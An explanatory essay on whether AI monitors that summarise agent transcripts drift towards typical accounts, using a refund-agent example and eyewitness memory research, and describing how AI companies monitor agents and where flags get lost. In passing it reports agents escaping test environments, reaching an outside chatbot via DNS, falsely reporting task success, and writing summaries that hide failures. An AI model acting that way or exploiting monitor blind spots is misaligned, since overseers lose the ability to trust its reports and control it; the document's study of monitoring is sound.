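# Schema-driven reporting errors when AI models monitor agents

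## AI monitors, their reports and the people who rely on them

A schema-driven reporting error is a mistake that makes an account of an event more typical than the event was. Psychologists have mostly studied it in eyewitnesses, who sometimes fill gaps in what they saw with what such scenes normally contain. The error may now also matter in AI monitoring, because companies have AI models work on long tasks with little supervision and use other models to read the records of that work and tell people what happened. If these monitors make the same mistake, their reports will be least reliable when something unusual has happened, which is when people most need them.

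An *agent* is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files, clicking buttons on a screen or sending messages. It repeatedly calls a tool and uses the result to choose its next call, sometimes for hours. Software around the agent logs its messages, tool calls, tool results and, where the developer keeps it, its written reasoning in a *transcript*. A *monitor* is an AI model that reads a transcript (or screenshots, for agents that operate a screen) and returns a verdict, a score or a written report. The *overseer* is the person who relies on that output to decide whether to stop the run, reverse a payment, open an investigation or take no action.

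Overseers at the companies that build the most capable models almost never read the transcripts, though in principle they could.

### Why people no longer read most transcripts

The main reason is volume. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the developers' own figures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, or one to two per thousand. People review about 50 of those, which is about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and around one in a million or lower of all transcripts. These numbers cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from the company's reporting that between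 one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding runs were sent for review.

A single project can also produce more text than a person could ever read. When OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, it ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to get through them.

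Reading transcripts carefully is expensive, even with AI help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, after a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The reviewers had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to cover. They planned two days on site but spent six, and running the models for the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. A company can afford this kind of review after a serious incident, but not for the 50 to 100 million transcripts a week that Anthropic's figures imply.

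### From the agent's run to a human decision

Companies put a series of filters between the transcripts and human reviewers. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) pieced together a generic version from public documents, warning that any particular developer's process may differ. In their version, an automated monitor flags transcripts, further filters reduce the number of flags, a summarising step condenses what remains, and people audit a minority of cases in depth.

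In most of these systems, the monitor starts reading after the agent's run has ended. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this offline monitoring. Some monitors do intervene during the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company built after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in cybersecurity tests. The classifier can block an attempt to escape the test environment before the tool call runs, end the task and alert a person. Monitors like this work mainly by blocking actions, but an offline monitor can only report them, so its usefulness depends on what it reports.

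The monitor then reads the transcript and produces an output, which may be anything from a number for how suspicious the run looks to several paragraphs on what the agent did and why. In March 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among the company's most powerful models, and it had access to everything the agent saw and did, including tool calls and written reasoning. It read the full history within about 30 minutes of the end of a conversation, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

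OpenAI has since added to this system. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, after failures that its existing tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning the full course of a run rather than single actions. By October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had four automated layers ahead of the human response: activation probes, which are detectors that work on a model's internal activity instead of its text; a model-based reviewer; an investigative agent; and an automated investigation. Several AI systems may therefore review a case before a person sees it.

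There is little published evidence on the filtering and summarising that follow monitoring. Anthropic's staff carry out about 50 reviews a week, after automated filtering and AI summarisation. The company acknowledges in its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising, which can involve summaries of summaries, or the human review. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers by planting failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to see which ones the reviewers would miss. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of the people who rely on these monitors, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

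The last stage is a person, who can respond quickly when the earlier stages work. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, an agent had used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. People can also dismiss correct flags. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some flagged training environments (the practice tasks on which a model learns) as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use longer than they should have been. Those flags concerned training tasks rather than agents' transcripts, so the case is only a partial parallel.

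GovAI points out that flags can also be lost before they reach a human reviewer. Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the harmful actions that a misaligned agent, one pursuing ends its developers did not intend, might take. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts reach human review, and later filters can discard flagged ones. The monitor's detection rate is therefore an upper bound on the share of attacks that reach a person, and outsiders cannot tell how far below it the actual share is. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that outside evaluators with access to a company should count the discarded flags directly. As a different measure, OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI considers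 this measure weak because employees may catch only the obvious cases.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time from attack to detection. It also recommends making the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. These would be real improvements, but the metrics almost entirely measure whether the right transcripts move through the pipeline. A monitor may also report what a transcript contains, and only the escalation rate would reflect errors in that report, and only indirectly. If the report misled a reviewer into letting an attack pass, the rate would fall without showing that the report was the cause.

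### Verdicts, descriptions and a skipped check

A monitor's *verdict* is its judgement on whether something is wrong. Its *description* is its account of what the agent did. Developers want both. For example, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) presents a method at OpenAI that uses reasoning models to detect from users' responses that a model has done something wrong, and to diagnose the failure. A monitor can get either the verdict or the description wrong while getting the other right.

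A shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. In a normal run the agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks that the order is eligible, issues the refund and replies. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. In one run the agent goes straight from reading the policy to issuing the refund. It never compares the delivery date with the limit, either in a tool call or in its written reasoning. A monitor reads the transcript and writes a report for the shop's overseer.

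| Usual step | In the transcript | In the monitor's report |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer | The agent matches name and email to an account | The agent verified the customer |
| Look up the order | The agent retrieves the order, including its delivery date | The agent found the order |
| Read the policy | The agent opens the page with the 30-day limit | The agent consulted the refund policy |
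| Check eligibility | Nothing | The agent confirmed that the order was eligible |
| Refund | The agent issues the refund | The agent issued the refund |
| Reply | The agent tells the customer the amount | The agent informed the customer |

Five of the six lines in the report are true. The false one concerns the only step the overseer had reason to worry about, and it is worded so ordinarily that an overseer who has read a hundred such reports has no reason to question it. The agent's reply mentions only the amount, so the monitor cannot have copied the claim from the agent. The order may well have been within the 30 days, in which case the shop lost nothing this time, but the report is still false about what the agent did.

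Suppose the monitor also gives each run a suspicion score. If an agent issues a refund without checking eligibility, the monitor might correctly give the run a high score but report that the agent confirmed eligibility. An overseer who reads that report may then close the case as a false alarm. If the monitor instead describes the run accurately but rates it as harmless, the rating is arguably wrong, but an overseer who reads the report can overrule it. An accurate description is therefore valuable even when the rating is poor, but only if somebody reads it. In a pipeline that forwards only flagged runs, usually nobody reads the report on a run rated harmless.

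An omission like this one is also hard to recover later. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 acknowledges that the company had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations caught misaligned behaviour. The company expected them to catch blatant cases, but thought they might miss subtler ones without a "smoking gun". A skipped check is harmless in most runs and need not involve misalignment, but it also leaves no suspicious command for an investigator to find. The only evidence is a gap between two normal-looking steps, and the monitor's report hides that gap.

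The monitor may have written that line because it lost track of a long transcript, or because it took the refund itself as proof that a check must have come before it. Another possible explanation, which gives schema-driven errors their name, comes from psychology. A *schema* is organised knowledge of what a kind of situation normally contains, such as the counter, till and shelves of a shop. A *script* is a schema for a sequence of events, such as the six steps of the refund. A reader who knows the script and sees five of its steps in order has good grounds to expect the sixth. This expectation is usually correct, and it helps both people and models read quickly. The reader makes an error by reporting the expected step as though it were in the record.

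It is unclear whether AI monitors sometimes report what usually happens instead of what the transcript or screenshot in front of them contains, and, if they do, how often and under what conditions. The comparison with eyewitnesses is suggestive but limited, because a witness reports from memory, whereas a monitor normally has the transcript available while it writes. That access might remove the problem altogether. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested for the error directly in monitors' written reports, so any answer has to rely on indirect evidence from experiments on human witnesses, on models that describe unusual images, and on models that read or summarise long records.

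## What eyewitness research found about schemas

When people retell a story from memory, they tend to make it more ordinary than it was. In a classic demonstration, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had English readers study "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story with many details that were strange to them, and write it out again after longer and longer intervals. He also passed stories along chains of people, each retelling the previous person's version. The retold versions became shorter and more conventional. For instance, canoes became boats, and a seal hunt became a fishing trip. In *Remembering* (1932), Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story using their general knowledge rather than replaying a stored copy. The book mostly gives examples rather than counts, so it shows what kinds of change to look for but not how often they happen.

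To count such changes, researchers need to separate how much a witness remembers from how accurate the witness's report is, a distinction Pansky, Koriat and Goldsmith draw in *Eyewitness Recall and Testimony*. In their example, a crime scene contains 20 pieces of information, and a witness reports 10 of them correctly plus two that were not there. The witness has remembered 50% of the scene, and 83% of the report is correct. Memory researchers traditionally focused on the first figure. A witness who fills gaps with typical details may well raise that figure, since typical details are often correct, while also adding false details to the report.

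### Steps that the story left out

To show that a report has drifted towards the typical, researchers first have to establish what is typical. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) gave each of 161 students one everyday situation, such as visiting a doctor or eating in a restaurant, and asked them to list about 20 things people generally do in it. The students agreed to a surprising degree. Of the 730 actions the restaurant group listed, only four were each listed by only one person. Bower and colleagues counted an action as part of the script if at least 25% of the group had listed it, a threshold they chose because the results had a natural gap there.

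The main question was whether people would remember script actions that they had never read. Eighteen students read 18 stories of about eight lines each, all of which left out many of the usual steps. After 20 minutes on another task, the students had a minute per story to write it down as close to word for word as they could. When they had read only one story of a given type, they wrote down on average three actions from the story and 0.8 that were only in the script. These unstated actions made up 19% of everything they recalled. The share rose to around 30% when they had also read a similar story, such as one about a dentist as well as one about a doctor.

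Bower and colleagues found the same thing when they showed 45 other students individual sentences and asked how sure they were of having read them, from 1 (very sure they had not) to 7 (very sure they had). Sentences from the stories averaged about 5.5, and false sentences that did not fit the script averaged 1.7. Unstated script actions averaged 3.9, rising to 4.8 when students had read three stories of the same type. The rating rose even when the steps had little in common except their place in the script. For example, students who had read about a dental hygienist X-raying a patient's teeth were more sure they had read in another story that a nurse took a patient's blood pressure.

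People also misremembered the order of actions. In some texts, the researchers moved a few actions out of their usual sequence and later asked people to arrange the actions in the order they had read them. People shifted the misplaced actions about 48% of the way back to their usual positions, but they hardly moved actions from lists with no fixed order in any consistent direction.

These experiments are clean, but they used texts, which normally leave out the obvious. If John talks to the doctor and then goes home in a story, he did enter the doctor's office at some point. A reader who misremembers the text as saying so is still right about what John did. An agent's transcript, however, includes every tool call, so if it shows no call to check a delivery date, the agent almost certainly did not make one. Filling in missing steps is therefore more defensible for Bower's readers than for a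 monitor. A monitor that treats a transcript like a story will make false statements based on inferences that would be reasonable for a story.

### Offices, robberies and testimony

Experiments with real places and filmed events avoid this problem because the researcher knows what was there. In 1981 William Brewer and James Treyens asked people who had briefly visited an office what they had seen there. According to Pansky and colleagues, people tended to list things that offices normally contain, including some that were not in this one.

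*Out of Place, Out of Mind* (Lew and Howe, 2016) reviews later studies that repeated the exercise with an office that also contained out-of-place objects, such as toys. People remembered the toys well and seldom imagined toys that were not there, but they often falsely remembered office equipment that was absent. Lampinen and colleagues (2001) also asked people whether they recollected seeing each object or just knew it had been there. For office items, people more often said they just knew, whether or not the item had been present. So a good score on typical objects does not necessarily mean that people remember them well.

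Holst and Pezdek (1992), in *Scripts for typical crimes and their effects on memory for eyewitness testimony*, brought the method into the courtroom. They first asked a mixed group of 247 people what happens in three types of robbery and found a high rate of agreement. They then played an audio recording of a mock trial in which an eyewitness mentioned some of the usual actions and not others. A week later, listeners recalled and recognised a significant number of the unmentioned actions as part of the testimony. (They did the same with actions that only the attorney had brought up.)

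This experiment is unusually relevant because the listeners had not seen any robbery. Like jurors, they worked from someone else's account, and an AI monitor also works from a record of events it did not witness. The parallel is limited, since Holst and Pezdek's listeners had a week to forget what they heard and had to answer without the recording.

Other researchers have found similar errors with films of crimes and of ordinary events. Lew and Howe list more than a dozen such studies across films, stories and rooms, including García-Bajos and Migueles's 2003 work on memory for a mugging. In general, they find that people are good at remembering typical things that happened, but also report typical things that did not. Viljoen's *The effect of cognitive schema on eyewitness memory* (2010) describes a robbery experiment by Greenberg, Westcott and Bailey (1998) with similar results. They surveyed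 120 people to find out which details were central to the robbery schema and which were peripheral. When they tested recognition, people made more errors about the central details. People know these details best, which makes it easy to accept a false one.

### Tuckey and Brewer's bank robbery

Police usually interview a witness several times over weeks or months, but most of the experiments so far tested memory only once. Michelle Tuckey and Neil Brewer published two papers in 2003 on what happens to different kinds of detail across repeated interviews.

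The first of these is Tuckey and Brewer's *How schemas affect eyewitness memory over repeated retrieval attempts* (2003). According to Viljoen, Tuckey and Brewer found out what people expect of a bank robbery by asking 234 students to answer yes or no to a list of statements, such as that the robber carries a weapon, behaves aggressively or is male. They then used the answers to sort the details of a filmed robbery into three classes.

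| Class of detail | Rule for sorting | Example | Accuracy over repeated interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | At least 25% of the students included it in the schema | The robber has a gun | No significant decline |
| Inconsistent | It contradicts a consistent detail | The robber is a woman | No significant decline |
| Irrelevant | It fits neither of the other classes | The colour of the floor | Significant decline |

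The cut-off is the same as Bower's, and it is low enough that a detail could count as part of the robbery schema even though three in four students had rejected it. The consistent class therefore probably mixes details that nearly everybody expects with details that are merely common, and the schema should have a weaker effect on the latter.

In two experiments, 106 and 97 participants watched the film of a staged robbery and then gave two to four interviews at intervals of three days to 12 weeks. The film contained all three kinds of detail, so every witness could remember or forget each kind.

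Witnesses remembered the details that mattered to the robbery, whether those details fitted the schema or contradicted it, and forgot the rest. For example, they remembered a woman robbing the bank, which contradicted the schema. They made so few errors about the inconsistent details that Tuckey and Brewer left those errors out of the analysis. This counts against the simple view that the mind replaces whatever does not fit the schema.

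The other surprise is that the typical but false details, or intrusions, did not become more frequent from one interview to the next. If people rely more on their schema as their memory of the film fades, the number of intrusions ought to grow. Witnesses may settle on a version in the first interview and then repeat it, false details included. Repeated interviews also differ from a longer delay without interviews. Kleider, Pezdek and colleagues (2008), whose work Viljoen also describes, did find errors based on stereotypes when people recalled an event after a delay.

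The second paper, *The influence of schemas, stimulus ambiguity, and interview schedule on eyewitness memory*, has more worrying results. Tuckey and Brewer also varied how ambiguous the crime was. Witnesses used their schema to interpret what they could not see clearly, so they gave fewer correct answers and reported more typical but false details.

An invented example, not taken from the film, shows how this might work. A bank robber keeps one hand in a coat pocket throughout the robbery. People expect bank robbers to have guns, so some witnesses will think the hand is holding one. Asked later about weapons, they report a gun. They are reporting, perhaps faithfully, what they thought they saw, rather than filling a gap in their memory.

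Tuckey and Brewer's data fit this reading. They asked witnesses whether they consciously recollected each detail or merely knew it, and those who saw the ambiguous version were more likely to report false memories that came with conscious recollection. A witness's feeling of having seen something is therefore a poor guide to whether it happened, at least when the view was unclear. In the office experiments, by contrast, typical objects mostly came with a vaguer sense of familiarity. A careful interviewer might catch an error based on familiarity by asking how the witness knows, but the question would not help much with an error that goes back to the original interpretation.

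Witnesses who waited longer for their first interview remembered less in it, but then forgot less over the later interviews. Memory for irrelevant details again declined the most.

### Right object, wrong place

All of these experiments tested whether people remember individual details. None tested whether people remember how those details go together, which is often what an investigator needs to know. For example, if several people were present at a fight and one of them used threatening language, it matters a great deal which person it was.

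In the first of Lew and Howe's three studies, 40 psychology students looked at photographs of a bathroom, a kitchen, a living room and an office. Each room contained some ordinary objects in odd places, such as a teapot on a kitchen stool. After a distracting task, the students saw a changed version of each photograph and had to decide whether particular objects had been in the same place before. Half of the students saw the teapot on the work surface, where teapots belong, and the other half saw it in a new odd place, on the low shelf of a table. The correct answer was no in both cases, but students wrongly said yes more often when the object had moved to its expected place.

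The comparison is well controlled because the object, the room and the original location are the same for both groups, and only the typicality of the new location differs. It doesn't show whether students misremembered where the teapot was or guessed that it was more likely to be on a work surface. Lew and Howe address that question across the three studies.

In the second and third studies, people had to recall the objects and put them back in the room. They were more likely to remember an ordinary object if they had seen it in an odd place. But they were also more likely to put such an object where it normally goes, instead of where they had seen it, compared with objects that did not belong in the room at all, such as a doll in the kitchen.

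Lew and Howe's explanation is that people store objects, places and the links between them somewhat separately. A teapot on a stool attracts attention, so people form stronger memories of both the teapot and the stool. But seeing a teapot also brings to mind the usual link between teapots and work surfaces. That link can interfere with the memory of where the teapot was, though not with the memory that there was one, so people sometimes remember the teapot on a work surface.

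If that is right, then noticing something odd and reporting it correctly are two separate achievements. An agent's run consists largely of links of this sort: which customer received the refund, which folder the deleted file was in, whether the approval came before the payment or after it. A reporter could mention every element of an unusual run and still put them together in the usual way. (Bower's readers did something similar when they moved actions back into their normal order.)

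### Four places where a schema can act

If a witness wrongly reports that a robber had a gun, the statement alone does not show when the error arose. Pansky and colleagues describe remembering as a process in which people encode an event, store it, retrieve or reconstruct it, and then decide what to report. A schema can cause errors at any of these stages, and the experiments above do not all concern the same stage.

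A schema can act while the event is still going on, by directing attention. People give little thought to what they expect, so the details of a routine action may never get into memory. Bower and colleagues found a small sign of this in reading times. Students read a sentence in 2.60 seconds when the sentence before it described the immediately preceding step in the script, and in 2.73 seconds when one step was missing in between. The effect did not grow with longer gaps. The schema also acted during the ambiguous robbery, by shaping what witnesses took the event to be.

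Memories of particular details weaken during storage, while a person's general knowledge of robberies stays much the same. The schema seems to help people keep details that connect to it, but other details, such as the floor colour, become harder to recover. Pansky and colleagues note that people reconstruct more when the memory trace is weak.

Bower and colleagues proposed a model of how retrieval might produce an intrusion. They suppose that reading a story leaves both a record of its sentences and a raised level of activity in the general script, strong for the steps the story mentioned and weak for the steps it skipped. When asked whether the story included checking in with the receptionist, a reader first searches the record and, on finding a match, quickly and confidently says yes. If there is no match, perhaps because that part of the record has faded, the reader judges by how active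 the step is in the general script, and an active step feels like something the story must have said.

This model explains the results better than one in which readers store a complete copy of the script for each story, with tags marking the steps they actually read. Both models predict false memories, which in the second occur once the tags fade. But separate copies don't explain why reading about the dentist should make people more confused about the doctor. That confusion is expected if both stories activate the same general step.

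Finally, schemas can affect what people decide to report. According to Pansky and colleagues, people estimate how likely a candidate answer is to be correct and volunteer it if the estimate passes a threshold, which depends on what they stand to gain from a correct answer and lose from a wrong one. They can also give a vaguer answer or say that they do not know. A typical detail is more likely to pass the threshold, even if the memory behind it is poor, because it seems right. Lew and Howe make the same point about objects: people need less evidence to accept that a kitchen contained a kettle than that it contained a doll. Some intrusions may therefore occur because a witness was too willing to report something plausible, even though their memory was not distorted.

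The comparison between eyewitnesses and AI monitors seems weakest for memory storage, because a monitor can still consult the transcript. But it must pick out the details that matter from a long record and decide what to write about them, and a schema can interfere with both steps in people even before they forget anything.

### How much detail people keep

In a 1983 review of the research on schemas, Joseph Alba and Lynn Hasher argued that memory keeps much more detail than schema theory allows. They rejected the idea that memory is mostly invention, which these experiments could easily suggest.

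Some of the best evidence that people remember events accurately comes from experiments cited to show that schemas distort memory. Bower and colleagues' recall experiment is often cited for the unstated actions students added to stories, but the students produced two to four times as many actions that were in the stories. That ratio understates the difference, because there were more unstated actions available to produce. By Bower's rough count, each story had eight stated script actions and about 12 unstated ones, so students who had read one story of a type recalled around 38% of the stated actions and produced around 7% of the unstated ones. They were tested after only 20 minutes, but Tuckey and Brewer's witnesses remembered the central details of a robbery for up to 12 weeks, including those that contradicted their expectations.

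There is also a good deal of evidence that people remember departures from a script better than the script itself. In their final experiment, Bower and colleagues added interruptions and dull, irrelevant remarks, such as one about the typeface of a menu, to six longer stories about routine activities. Twenty-four students later recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the routine actions and 32% of the irrelevant remarks. Neuschatz and colleagues (2002) showed people a film of a lecture in which the lecturer did some expected things, like writing on the blackboard, and some unexpected ones, like smoking a cigarette. According to Viljoen, people remembered the unexpected actions more accurately and more vividly.

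The usual explanation is that surprising things attract attention, so people process them more thoroughly. People are also reluctant to accept a false memory of something surprising, such as the lecturer smoking, because they think they would remember it if it had happened.

Viljoen ran an experiment of this kind with 60 people in South Africa, where car hijackings are common enough for most people to have a clear idea of what one looks like. One group watched a film of a typical hijacking and the other a film of an atypical one. The second group remembered more overall, and was better at recalling what the hijackers looked like and said, but no better at recalling what they did or in what order things happened. Since the two groups watched different films, some of the difference may have nothing to do with schemas. Still, the results suggest that an unusual event may not improve memory for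 actions and their order, which are what a report on an agent is mostly about.

Unexpected details are not always remembered better, either. In an experiment by Pozzulo and Weeks (2007), described in Viljoen's review, 101 people watched one of two staged muggings and remembered the expected and unexpected details about equally well. In another experiment in the review, by Rice and Okun (1994), memory for schema-inconsistent information faded over two weeks while memory for consistent information held up. Lew and Howe add that the unexpected items have to be rare, because people may stop treating a room as a kitchen if half of what is in it does not belong there.

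Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "irrelevant". Tuckey and Brewer use it for details like the colour of the floor, which people forget. Lew and Howe use it for the doll in the kitchen, which people remember very well. These results don't really conflict. Neither the floor nor the doll is part of the schema, but only the doll attracts attention. Memory depends less on whether a detail deviates from the schema than on whether the person notices the deviation.

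### Small deviations

Alba and Hasher's point and the intrusion experiments can both be right if errors are concentrated in certain kinds of detail. Witnesses are fairly unlikely to misreport a striking departure from the schema, but they are more likely to misreport departures that are easy to miss and details for which the schema supplies a default.

Bower and colleagues' final experiment has a result that points in this direction. They had used three kinds of interruption. In an *obstacle*, something blocks the next step, as when a diner cannot read the French menu. A *distraction* gives the person something else to do, such as cleaning up spilled soup. An *error* is a step with the wrong outcome: the diner orders a hamburger and gets a hot dog. Students recalled 60% of the obstacles and 56% of the distractions, but only 42% of the errors, which was not reliably better than the 38% for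 routine actions. Bower and colleagues describe an error as an unexpected value in a standard slot of the script. The meal arrives, as it always does. It just happens to be the wrong one. (They were unsure whether the differences between the three kinds would hold up with other stories.)

In a field experiment by the psychologist Daniel Yarmey (1993), which Viljoen also reviews, two young women approached members of the public, asked for directions or for help finding lost jewellery, and talked to them for about 15 seconds. Researchers then asked the 651 participants to describe the woman they had met. Both women were blonde, but one had blue eyes and the other had green. People recalled the blue-eyed woman relatively well, but their recall of the green-eyed woman's eye colour was very inaccurate. Viljoen suggests that people associate blonde hair with blue eyes. With only two women, there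 could be other explanations, and green eyes may be harder to identify. But this is the sort of mistake that schema theory predicts, because green eyes are not surprising enough to stand out and people can fill in the colour they expect.

A skipped step is probably at least as vulnerable as a changed one, because a reader could notice the sentence about the hot dog, but a missing step leaves only a gap. People filled such gaps in Bower's recall and recognition experiments and in Holst and Pezdek's mock trial. The links between details are the next most vulnerable, on Lew and Howe's evidence, even when the details themselves are memorable. Details so unclear that people use the schema to interpret them rank alongside these links. Witnesses also tend to leave out details that have no place in the schema, like the floor, but these omissions make a report less complete without making it more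 typical.

This ordering comes from separate experiments. Nobody in this literature seems to have compared a skipped step, a changed value and a striking addition within the same event. Still, the ordering gives a fairly definite expectation for the shop's refund agent. If the agent had sent the whole customer database to a stranger, a human reader with the same habits as these witnesses would very likely have remembered and reported it. The same reader would be much more likely to make an error if the agent had refunded the right amount to the wrong one of two orders, issued the refund before looking up the policy, or never checked the delivery date.

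## How to tell a schema-driven error from other mistakes

A monitor's report contains a schema-driven reporting error if it departs from the record in a way that makes the run look more typical than it was. Anyone with the transcript and the report can check for a departure. To tell whether it makes the run look more typical, they also need to know what a typical run looks like, and they have to learn this independently of the report, as Bower and colleagues did by surveying students.

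For agents, an event's typicality can be measured as the share of a large number of comparable runs in which it happens. If the shop's agent checks eligibility in 99 of every 100 refunds, checking has a typicality of 0.99 and skipping the check has a typicality of 0.01. Reporting a skipped check as completed therefore replaces an event of typicality 0.01 with one of 0.99. The reverse error is equally false, but it makes the run look less typical, so it isn't schema-driven.

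The definition covers only the direction of an error, but the name also implies that the monitor's expectations caused it. A single report isn't enough to establish this, because several other faults can produce errors in the same direction.

### Six forms of the error

There are at least six ways for a report to make a refund run more ordinary than it was.

| Form | In the transcript | In the monitor's report |
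|---|---|---|
| A usual step added | The agent never compares the delivery date with the 30-day limit | The agent confirmed that the order was eligible |
| An unusual act renamed as a usual one | The agent changes the delivery date in the order record | The agent checked the delivery date |
| An odd detail dropped | The agent opens two other customers' orders before the right one | The agent looked up the order |
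| Events put back in their normal order | The agent issues the refund and then opens the policy | The agent consulted the policy and issued the refund |
| An act assigned to the usual actor | The agent approves its own exception to the policy | A manager approved an exception |
| An ordinary motive supplied | The agent writes that it is refunding the customer to end the complaints | The agent issued the refund because the order met the policy |

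If the monitor reports a step the agent never took, that error is an intrusion. Omitted details are harder to score, because a summary like "the agent looked up the order" is true even though it is incomplete. Motives are harder still, because a transcript only includes them if the developer keeps the agent's written reasoning.

Similar errors appear in medical notes written by AI. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from what doctor and patient say. Two of the products wrote up telephone consultations with findings from a physical examination, which nobody can do by telephone. In another case, reception still had to arrange a heart tracing, but the note recorded it as done in clinic that day. All these errors made the notes more like typical ones. Like a monitor, a scribe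 turns a record into an account for a busy professional.

The same products also made errors that did not shift the record toward what is typical. They recorded a patient who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman", and another, whose name was inaudible, as Gemzar, a chemotherapy drug. So the products may simply make many kinds of error, some of which happen to produce typical-looking details.

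### Other explanations for the same error

The simplest alternative to a schema-driven error is a random invention. Researchers who study summaries call unsupported statements hallucinations, and they distinguish intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something that isn't in it. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) explains this distinction in a discussion of medical notes. It doesn't help much to identify schema-driven errors, because an invented eligibility check and an invented phone call to the customer are both extrinsic, but only the check is typical of a refund.

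*When Less is More* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in models that compress a text into a short numerical code, from which another model reconstructs the text. In *knowledge overwriting*, the reconstruction replaces a fact in the source with the expected one, so a white strawberry becomes red. In *semantic drift*, the meaning changes without moving towards what is typical, as when "Alice hit Bob" becomes "Bob hit Alice".

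An experimenter can separate expectation from random invention by comparing false reports of typical and atypical things when both are absent. A classic memory test works this way. People study a list with words such as "doze", "bed" and "snore" but not "sleep", and many later remember "sleep" as well. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave this test to language models and compared how often they falsely reported missing words that fit the list's theme and missing words that were unrelated to it. The larger models did not make the human error. Recognising words from short lists is much easier than reporting on a long transcript, but this result is a good reason not to assume that models share the human tendency.

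A monitor may also miss a detail because the transcript is long. If length is the only cause, the monitor should miss usual and unusual details about equally often and do better on a shorter version of the transcript. But length and expectation can also combine, since a monitor may miss a detail in a long transcript and then report what it expected instead.

A monitor that defers to the agent's own account can write the same sentence as one that relies on a schema. *MCAIR* (2026) uses the term *agent completion unfaithfulness* for cases where an agent fails at a task but its final report states or strongly implies that it succeeded. A monitor that trusts such a report will describe a normal, completed task even if it had no expectation of its own. There is some evidence of deference. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the runs of agents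 that work with hospital records and asked six models to find them. When the models could also read the agent's reasoning, their score for detecting misreported clinical values fell by 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no detection) to 1 (perfect detection). Removing the agent's account from the transcript would show how much of a monitor's error comes from deference.

Deliberate misreporting is the hardest alternative to distinguish from a schema-driven error, because a monitor that wanted to protect an agent would also make the run look ordinary. Something similar has happened in the summaries that agents write of their own work, which periodically replace their history during long tasks. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that some summaries written during training contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI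 flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. A monitor that misreports on purpose should mainly hide incriminating details and describe harmless oddities accurately. Schema-driven errors should distort harmless oddities too, perhaps more often than incriminating details if models resemble the witnesses who remembered striking events well.

Finally, a model may notice a discrepancy and still give the wrong verdict. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that models had given for calling a run safe. In nine of them, the model acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. An evaluation that counts only verdicts would record these nine as failures to notice the contradiction, when the models had instead misjudged whether it mattered.

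### Hard cases

Suppose a monitor leaves out the two other customers' orders because it rated them as unimportant. A two-sentence summary has to leave out nearly everything, and Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) accept in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that a concise clinical note can legitimately omit facts from a consultation. Whether the omission is an error depends on what the report implies. Leaving out the two orders makes the report false if it purports to list every order the agent opened, but not if it only mentions the refund.

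Short reports can still lean towards the typical as a group. A monitor that drops odd details more often than equally important routine ones would suggest this. That comparison needs an agreed scale of importance, which models don't have by default. In Fox and colleagues' tests, two models that graded the importance of the same details reached a kappa of only 0.177 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A different pair of models, given a written rubric, reached 0.662. An experimenter should therefore write the rubric before reading any reports.

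Another difficulty is that the agent may have compared the dates without writing anything down. The report's claim that the agent confirmed eligibility could then be true, but the transcript, which is all the monitor had, would still not support it. The monitor could accurately report that the transcript shows no eligibility check. Reporting that the agent "presumably" checked is a little risky but also acceptable, because it marks the claim as an inference.

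What is typical can vary from place to place. If this shop's agents usually skip the check, wrongly reporting that an agent completed it makes the run look more like a typical refund in general but less like a typical refund at this shop. I would call that a schema-driven error only relative to refunds in general, so a study has to state which set of runs it uses to define what is typical.

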